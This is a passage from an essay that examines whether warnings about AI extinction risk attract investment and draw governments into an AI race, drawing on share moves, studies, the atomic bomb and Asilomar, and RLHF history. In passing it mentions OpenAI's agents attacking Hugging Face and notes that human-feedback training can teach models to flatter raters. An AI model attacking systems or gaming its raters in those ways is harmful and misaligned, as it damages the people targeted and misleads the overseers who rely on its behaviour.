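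Warnings from employees who resign are also hard to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race because they thought no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

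Two colleagues who had not resigned supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals that people intend), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An investor might learn from these posts that AI is powerful, but also that the company's own experts don't know how to control what it plans to build.

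Still, Coxon's sincerity doesn't settle what effect he had. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him predicting "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and could revolutionize any field overnight. Most of that prediction would also work as marketing. Serazio treats both Coxon and Amodei as part of the sales pitch, but Coxon's motives deserve less suspicion. Amodei runs a company that benefits if people think its models are powerful, whereas Coxon publicly attacked that company and left it. If his posts raised its value, he did so by accident, like the critics Vinsel describes.

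Another objection is that AI is, as Serazio himself says, deeply unpopular, and warnings of extinction are unlikely to make people like it more. The more than seventy commercials he studied had themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so the companies' paid advertising seems to rely on reassurance. This weakens the claim that fear wins over ordinary customers more than the claim that it attracts investors, who can dislike a technology and still expect it to be profitable.

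### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that believed talk of danger attracted investors would presumably stress the danger when asking them for money. In the filing for its share sale, which became public in October 2026, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

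However, that section is a poor guide to what a company thinks will attract investors. Companies list everything that could go wrong partly because shareholders who lose money may sue over an omitted risk. The rest of the filing is more informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger of extinction seriously, read it closely and reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly there, plays down the danger quite a lot, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

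Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Investors therefore read much more about how powerful AI will become than about how it might go wrong. This suggests that Anthropic and its advisers did not see the danger as a selling point, at least in a legal document. The investors had probably heard the company's warnings elsewhere, so the filing can't show whether those warnings had already made them more eager to invest.

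Investors also had ordinary reasons to be interested. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

### How shares moved in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in the development of the most powerful models. Altman and Musk supported him. On Monday, investors sold shares in AI chip companies. Nvidia closed down 3.36%, losing about $177 billion in market value, and ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, fell 7.25%, as the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reported in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026).

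Shares in some of the biggest buyers of chips rose that morning, with Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that these companies must keep building data centers if AI keeps improving quickly, but can stop building and collect the profits from the ones they have if progress slows. Investors therefore seem to have taken the news mainly as a forecast of lower spending.

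If warnings from companies made investors think AI was more valuable, Nvidia might have been expected to rise. But Amodei had asked for a slowdown as well as describing a danger, and the request alone could explain the fall. Other bad news that day, including higher oil prices and rising interest rates, probably explains only part of the drop, since the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell just 0.56%. If Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the index, the wider market's fall would explain about 1.1 percentage points of its 3.36% drop.

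Nvidia's shares had also fallen by about 5% over the previous four trading days, the week in which Coxon's resignation became news. This was the closest thing to a test of how investors respond to a warning from someone who has left the industry, and the shares should have risen if the sales-pitch argument were right. But one company's shares in one week are very weak evidence, and they may have fallen for other reasons.

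News about revenue had a larger effect. On 27 August Nvidia's shares rose 8.74%, adding $441.5 billion to its value, after the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year. That gain was two and a half times its loss on 14 September.

Some investors expected a slowdown to send money elsewhere. The analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing, and the Chinese laboratory Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend. If he is right, a warning from the leading companies could draw investment to competitors that ignore it. Luria doubted there would be any slowdown, because none of the laboratories had stopped training new models.

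Share prices are only an indirect measure of investment in building AI. Someone who buys an Nvidia share usually buys it from another investor, so Nvidia gets none of the money. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in September 2026, and their funding came from negotiated deals that don't show up in daily share prices.

### Larger studies of investors

Two studies of share prices cover longer periods. For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and a risk. A computer program grouped them into recurring themes, which Shen matched to seven kinds of harm. Shen then measured how strongly each American company's shares moved with unexpected news about each kind, and whether the most sensitive shares earned higher returns.

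Only news classed as misinformation had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month than the least sensitive, after adjustment for common market factors. The label is slightly misleading, because peaks in this kind of news mostly coincided with political events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Shen suggests that investors were responding to how clear future regulation was. This is an interpretation of the result, but it fits the idea that investors care about how governments will respond to a warning.

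The study can't show how investors respond to warnings of extinction. One of the seven categories covers failures of AI safety, but the matching process gave it no weight in any theme, so Shen could not test it. At least one article in the sample was about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction, but such articles did not form a separate theme. The method also compares companies with one another, so it would miss the effect of a warning that raised investment in all of them equally.

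Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, looked for moments when the share prices of major American AI companies became volatile together while the rest of the economy did not. She traced these shocks to acquisitions, product launches, new versions of products, and regulation, but not to warnings about AI danger. Warnings may have had little effect, or their effect may have been too gradual for a method that looks for sudden movements.

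A rise in interest rates would not show whether investors had taken in the promise of AI or the warnings about it. Economists expect rates to rise if people believe AI will make them much richer, and also if they think it may kill them, since both beliefs are reasons to save less.

No published study appears to have tracked venture capital before and after warnings, and no survey seems to have asked investors whether warnings made them more willing to invest. The best direct evidence about one large investor is Microsoft's internal emails, which show that the company invested in OpenAI in 2019 out of fear of falling behind Google. The emails do not suggest that talk of catastrophe made OpenAI more attractive.

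### Experiments on the public

A warning can attract investment in the way critics describe only if people conclude that AI is dangerously powerful, and then that it is valuable. Researchers have found some support for the first step. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

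In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The increase was less certain on a ten-point scale. In the second experiment, they also asked participants how powerful they thought AI was, which is closer to what an investor would care about, but they do not report the result in the article's main text.

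Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to testing the second step. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, but they also gave 97 people articles warning of severe danger, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading, participants thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that safety tests work than they had before.

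The readers did not become noticeably more likely to say that AI would replace human workers. On a combined measure of six questions, the data fitted no change about seven times better than a change. This is evidence against Serazio's link between AI's power to wipe out civilization and its ability to answer email. However, some of the questions asked whether AI would match human doctors and teachers, while others asked whether people would prefer AI to them. A frightened reader might become more impressed by an AI doctor but less willing to see one, which would hide the effect in the combined measure. The separate questions were inconclusive, and Hou and colleagues could compare these 97 people only with their own earlier answers, because there was no comparison group.

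Real audiences can also change their minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Newcomers to the subject gave higher estimates of the risk after the talk. The survey didn't ask about investing, and people who attend a talk about extinction are not typical of the public, let alone investors.

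### Why the spending after 2023 proves little

Serazio points out that companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI since the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. So the letter did not deter investors for long, though this doesn't show that it attracted them.

Other reasons to invest appeared at about the same time as the warnings. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter. Nvidia forecast far more revenue than analysts expected on 24 May 2023, and the laboratory heads' statement on extinction came out on 30 May. Someone who bought Nvidia shares that June could have been responding to either. Better models also prompt both warnings and investment, so the two would tend to rise together even if investors ignored every warning. Shen found that articles on the risks of AI grew from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with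 a sharp rise after 2022, when revenue and capabilities were also growing fast.

A study could separate these causes by listing prominent warnings with the exact time of each, leaving out any that came within a few days of a product launch, a financial report or a new law. For each remaining warning, researchers would take the actual return on AI shares and subtract the return expected given the rest of the market. They would separate company warnings from those of scholars, campaigners and departing employees, and calls for a slowdown from statements that only describe a danger. Resignations would be especially useful because the company doesn't choose their timing.

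Such a study would need many warnings. Suppose an AI company's shares typically move 2.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. The average over 25 warnings would then have a margin of error of about one percentage point. Researchers could barely detect an average rise of 1%, and they would miss a smaller one, even if it added billions of dollars to the market value of a company of Nvidia's size.

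An experiment could better show why investors put money into AI companies. Researchers could describe an invented AI company to professional investors and ask each to divide a sum of real money between it and a safer investment. One group would read only basic facts, and a second would also read that the product will soon be able to do most office work. A third would read the same claim followed by the company's own warning that later versions might escape human control, and a fourth would read the same text with the warning coming from an independent scientist instead.

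If the third group invested more than the second, danger itself would be attracting money. If both invested equally but more than the first, the claim about power would explain the increase, and a company could make that claim without frightening anyone. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether it matters who gives the warning. Researchers could also ask each investor how likely heavy regulation is, which would help separate p from q.

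The hardest part of testing this in an experiment would be finding investors who have not already heard the warnings. By late 2026 nearly every professional investor knew that some experts expect AI to kill people, so one more warning might change nothing. The experiment would show how much another warning matters now, but not how much the first ones mattered between 2010 and 2015, when DeepMind and OpenAI were looking for money and very few people had heard the argument.

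## Whether warnings draw governments into the race

Unlike founders and investors, governments can order or forbid AI development. They also employ people to imagine what an enemy might do with a new technology. When a scientist tells such an official that a machine could kill everyone, the scientist usually means that nobody should build it, but the official may imagine a rival having it. Security officials mostly deal with threats that one country poses to another, whereas an accident would threaten both. They also expect to be blamed if a rival gets ahead, and they seldom get credit for preventing a disaster.

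Michael Kuiken's answer to an interviewer shows how this works. He sits on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had recently proposed a national programme to build AGI first. Axios (2025) asked how the commission had taken account of the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the United States government had this capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. He added that there were definitely risks along the way, but he mainly addressed who should own AGI rather than whether anyone could control it.

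### The letter to Roosevelt

The best-documented case of scientists warning a government that then joined a race is the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and at first relied on secrecy to keep it from the Nazis. Early in 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their measurements of the neutrons that uranium gives off when it splits. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in April. Later that month two scientists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German authorities that nuclear physics would probably make far more powerful explosives possible. They saw the matter as a competition without needing a foreign warning, and wrote that the first country to use such explosives would have an unsurpassable advantage.

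Szilard then turned to governments. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, though this was much less certain than the reaction itself. One such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and he asked the government to secure uranium and help speed up the experiments.

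The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October. By Sachs's account, the president said the point was to see that the Nazis didn't blow them up, and called for action. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, who headed the National Bureau of Standards. Its first grant was $6,000. Szilard later complained that official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year.

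Historians who doubt the letter's importance point to this slow start and to British research. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. Britain's MAUD committee took up their idea and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Roosevelt approved a much larger American effort that October, after his science adviser Vannevar Bush described the British findings. The army took over the effort in 1942, and it became the Manhattan Project.

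Einstein's letter may still have helped, since it gave physicists a way to reach the president and led to funding for some early research. But neither the British nor the German work depended on it. Alarm alone seems to have had little effect on the American government, which acted on a large scale when scientists could show that the weapon would work and might be ready in time for the war.

### What the scientists asked for

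Einstein's letter is an awkward precedent for most warnings about AI, because he asked the government to hurry. Frisch and Peierls also used their warning to argue for building a bomb. They wrote that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one, so Britain should start production quickly even if it never meant to attack with it.

By contrast, leaders rejected two early warnings that asked for restraint. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before it was ready, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. The two leaders refused, and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and some of them called it a danger to humanity as a whole. According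 to one official at a January 1950 meeting, President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he said there was no choice but to go ahead.

Neither warning prevented a race, but they don't seem to have started one. The hydrogen bomb already had powerful supporters, including the physicist Edward Teller, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb five months before Truman's decision to develop it. Truman's reasoning would have been the same if the scientists had kept quiet.

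Keeping quiet can also tip off a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on uranium fission. He guessed that the work had become secret because the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* treats the Manhattan Project as a sprint based on a mistake, begun by well-meaning people who were convinced that they were competing with a totalitarian regime for survival. The mistake was reasonable in 1939, because Germany did have a uranium project and nobody outside could see how far it would go. Germany decided against an all-out effort in 1942, but the belief in a race kept driving the Allied project. Even after the Allies found, by the end of 1944, that Germany had no bomb, few scientists quit.

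### A ban that may have advertised a weapon

Another story about warnings concerns the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. According to histories of Japan's germ weapons, Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, learned about the ban and reasoned that nobody would outlaw a weapon that didn't work. He later ran Unit 731, which killed thousands of people in occupied China through experiments and attacks.

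If the ban did inspire Ishii, it was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. That is plausible but hard to prove, because much of what historians know about his early thinking comes from interrogations and testimony after 1945. As a specialist in bacteria, he could have had the idea anyway, and Germany had already infected its enemies' horses and mules during the First World War. He also toured Europe and America from 1928 to 1930, and on his return he told his superiors that other powers were studying germ weapons. He wanted money for a laboratory, and both the ban and the foreign research helped him argue for it, so he may have cited the ban without having been inspired by it.

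The protocol also did little to hinder Ishii. Japan had signed it but did not ratify it until 1970, and it banned the use of germ weapons but not research on them. Even if the ban did catch his interest, that wouldn't show that it did more harm than good. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely avoided using gas and germ weapons on the battlefield, although fear of retaliation may explain this better than the treaty does.

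### Why the biologists could pause

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is the usual example of a warning that led to restraint. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour-causing viruses. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented the main technique, were among the signers.

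At the Asilomar conference in California the following February, about 140 people agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, turned this approach into rules for the scientists it funded.

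The circumstances were very different from those of 1939, and some of them are different again for AI.

| | Uranium, 1939–41 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | Scientists in countries at war or close to it | A small number of laboratories, mostly academic | Several American and Chinese companies |
| Military value | Possibly decisive | Little, in the eyes of most who took part | Possibly decisive |
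| Who controlled the work | Governments, in secret | Scientists and public funders | Companies that need investors |
| What the warners wanted | A faster programme | A short pause on some experiments | Mostly a slowdown, but some want to beat China |

The biologists were also asking for little. They gave up a few kinds of experiment for some months, and nobody had to abandon a career or a company. Little money was at stake during the pause, because Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976.

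Military value probably mattered most. Despite signing a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat at about the time of the pause. This secret organisation went on to use genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. The Western scientists' restraint didn't stop a government that saw the same techniques as a weapon. There is no good evidence that their warning gave Soviet leaders the idea, and Soviet biologists were already pressing for money to catch up with the West.

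### Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports his predictions that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months and that superintelligence would become the United States' most important national defence project.

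The essays were partly a warning. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner asked whether humanity would avoid destroying itself along the way. But he also wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe, which is the mixture of competition and caution that Karnofsky had described.

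He opened the chapter with lines from Winston Churchill's 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", in which Churchill wrote that scientists might find a way to make a bomb no bigger than an orange that could destroy a whole block of buildings. In August 1941, as prime minister, Churchill approved the British work on the atomic bomb, remarking that he was quite content with existing explosives but that Britain must not stand in the path of improvement.

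The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), approved by all 12 members, appeared in November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which defence orders suppliers must fill first.

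The timing and the goal suggest that Aschenbrenner influenced the commission. His essays had circulated widely, and Ivanka Trump recommended them to her followers that September. However, Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners himself. He gave them a different reason, that China could surprise the United States at any time and the country should not rely on its intelligence agencies to notice. Axios shortened the interview, so he may have mentioned Aschenbrenner in a part that was cut. The commission's members were also likely to see almost any new technology as a contest, since Congress had created the commission to study how trade with China affects national security.

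Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission offered little evidence for this. Its nearly 800-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the proposed American programme.

### Whether officials needed the warnings

Governments were competing over AI well before 2024. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set mostly industrial targets and also called for laws and ethical standards. Vladimir Putin said the same year that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged the United States to win the technological competition with China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Officials could justify all of this by pointing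 to drones, surveillance, codebreaking and economic growth, without believing that AI could end humanity.

Many of the officials who most want to win the AI race also reject the warnings. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Fear of extinction did not seem to be his reason for racing.

The warnings may have influenced what governments think they are racing towards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower all the others. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of it. These two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its makers can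 control it. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a lot of human work without overturning the balance of power.

An official who moves from the replacement view to the dominance view has accepted most of what people who warn about extinction believe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also popularised the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", which people who want America to win the race now use for what the winner would gain. So warnings probably helped lead some officials to see a general rivalry over AI as a race for AGI. It is much harder to show that warnings changed what governments spent or built, since companies were already pursuing AGI with private money.

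### Bessent's answer

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest official reply to the warnings on 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

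Bessent held this opinion before that week's warnings. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported it in June. His remark also responded to a proposal that most of the people giving warnings weren't making. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the company employees who signed the July open letter wanted an international framework because they accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. One of them, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and feared that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks.

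An agreement with China is possible only if China would also slow down, and Bessent said it wouldn't. But eight days later he seemed more willing to find out whether it would. Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China at talks that weekend. Later in September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

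International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that in October Bessent still criticised AI "alarmism", though he accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. In November he said the American and Chinese governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

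It's hard to know how much the warnings contributed to these talks. Trump and Xi had their own reasons to meet, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that summer may have worried officials more than any resignation did. Even so, the Trump administration began discussing the risks with its main rival in the same month that warnings from inside the laboratories reached their widest audience. The administration kept competing, but the talks are the opposite of what a simple version of the acceleration claim predicts.

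### A race that could become real

Some scholars doubt that China has been running the race that American officials describe. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they think American determination to win could provoke it into doing so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh titled an essay on the race *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Still, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that the leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent.

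Aschenbrenner's own wording supports those who doubt that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. In 2024 he wrote about what might happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for the race, which implies that it had not yet done so. The evidence of a race is stronger for Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and Chinese developers have been closing the gap with their American rivals. Outsiders also don't know the Chinese leadership's private plans. Xi has called for China and the United States to coordinate on safety, but a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the one ahead to slow down.

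The United States raced against an imaginary lead during the Cold War. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in favour of the Soviet Union, and the United States built up its missiles. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to fire, far fewer than the United States had. *Are you really in a race?* treats this as a repeat of the mistake about the German bomb. A false claim about a rival can be worse than a false claim about a technology, because the rival sees the build-up and responds to it.

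Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs give each state 3 points if both hold back, 1 point if both race, and nothing to a state that holds back alone. If b is one state's estimate of the chance that the other is racing, and L is what a state gets if it races alone, then racing is worth b + (1 − b)L and holding back is worth 3(1 − b).

With L at 3, as they set it, any suspicion that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. If the state accepts that it might lose control of the AI it builds, and L falls to 2, it should race only if b is above one half. If L falls to 1, the threshold rises to two thirds. A warning about loss of control therefore makes restraint easier, because a state can tolerate more doubt about its rival. But when b is 1, as Bessent assumed on 8 September, racing is the better choice however low L is. For a government that believes China will never pause,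 warnings about the technology therefore don't change the better choice. These numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on treating a rival's victory as worse than a race in which both sides take part, which someone who thinks nobody could control superintelligence would not accept.

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI supported the limits on chip sales to China, which might slow a competitor and keep the most dangerous work in fewer hands. Others with the same worries replied that few policies were more likely to convince China that it was in a race. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has measured which is larger. The limits also had strong support from people who simply wanted to hold back China's military.

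Warnings that officials fully believed could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have sometimes started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is unlikely over AI at present, partly because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and partly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. If warnings made superintelligence seem a real prospect, leaders might take the risk of losing control more seriously, but they might also be readier to attack a rival that seemed close to building it.

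The two governments have begun to give each other some information that could lower b. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side has agreed to build AI more slowly. On 19 November, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

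## What warnings have done to slow AI or make it safer

Warnings probably helped to start OpenAI, and they gave some officials the idea of a race for AGI. They have also led people to take precautions, but only those that nobody would have taken otherwise count in the warnings' favour. Companies want AI that does what they ask, and governments usually end up regulating powerful technologies, so some safety work would have happened even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

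### The growth of a research field

Around 2005 only a handful of people, most of them at Yudkowsky's institute or working with Bostrom at Oxford, studied how to control machines more intelligent than their makers. By 2022 about 400 people worked directly on catastrophic risks from AI, according to an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The warnings must account for much of this growth, since companies in 2014 had little commercial reason to study how a system that nobody yet knew how to build might deceive its owners. Many of these researchers found the subject through Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing, and Open Philanthropy funded much of the work because its leaders took the danger seriously.

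It is less clear how much the research has reduced the danger. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a problem people had been working on for well over a decade.

For most of that time, the people giving the warnings did not try to slow AI development. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, described how people who feared extinction had dismissed the idea. Some thought that slowing the careful developers would hand the lead to reckless ones. Others thought the world could never coordinate, or didn't want to fall out with friends at the AI companies. Grace found this odd, because the same people had been willing to try something as ambitious as designing a perfectly good superintelligence.

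She also argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, such as human cloning, nuclear energy and genetically modified food. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Most of these technologies offered little military advantage, so they are an imperfect guide to AI. But if Grace was right about her colleagues, few of the people giving warnings before 2022 were trying to slow AI down, so it is not surprising that they didn't slow it.

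### Training from human feedback

Some of the safety research made AI more powerful, or at least much easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. It began as an answer to a safety problem. People often can't write down exactly what they want, and a machine that pursues a badly written goal may do harm. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and others at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a person could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by picking the better clip from each of about 900 pairs of short clips.

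A language model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. To correct this, paid raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

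An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Christiano hoped that training models on human feedback would be a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, but the commercial benefit came first. OpenAI found that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI then used human feedback to train ChatGPT.

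Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues in *Pragmatism and Pessimization* that safety researchers at both companies and at Anthropic made language models larger, added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and justified both as safety work. He traces DeepMind's first large language model to Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who came from OpenAI and knew how far ahead it was. Irving later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Ngo also points out that Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant so that the company would have something to make helpful, honest and harmless.

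Christiano has defended his part in this. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, and that holding back training on human feedback would have created an overhang, meaning unused potential that developers could later exploit all at once. Ngo replies that a comparison between GPT-3 and a smaller model trained on human feedback shows how much the feedback added. Another researcher told him that this result probably exaggerates the gain, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please its raters.

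His answer on overhangs is stronger. He writes that people who sped up algorithms assumed a shortage of chips would limit progress later, while others used similar reasoning to defend speeding up something else. If safety researchers find reasons to speed up every ingredient of AI progress, nothing remains to slow it down. He remembers Sam Altman arguing that faster progress in algorithms would relieve an overhang in computing power. He then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

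Ngo relies partly on memory and on guesses about his colleagues' motives. He has withdrawn one accusation about the publication of the scaling laws after seeing new evidence. He also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He claims more firmly that people who regularly achieve the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with power.

Safety researchers' work on training language models with human feedback probably brought usable chatbots forward by months or a few years, but did not make them possible. Companies already had strong reasons to make models follow instructions, and in 2021 Google researchers published a simpler method that used written instructions and example answers. Training with human feedback also gave safety researchers a way to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, though it can teach models to flatter their raters.

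A reply to Ngo from a researcher at ACS, a small safety group, illustrates why restraint is rare. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning, but published none of it. The researcher said that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another commenter answered that anyone who really believes AI could kill everyone should find it easy to turn down the money. The researcher thought most people don't refuse for long, because their beliefs shift until the better-paid work seems harmless or even helpful.

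### The letter and the statement of 2023

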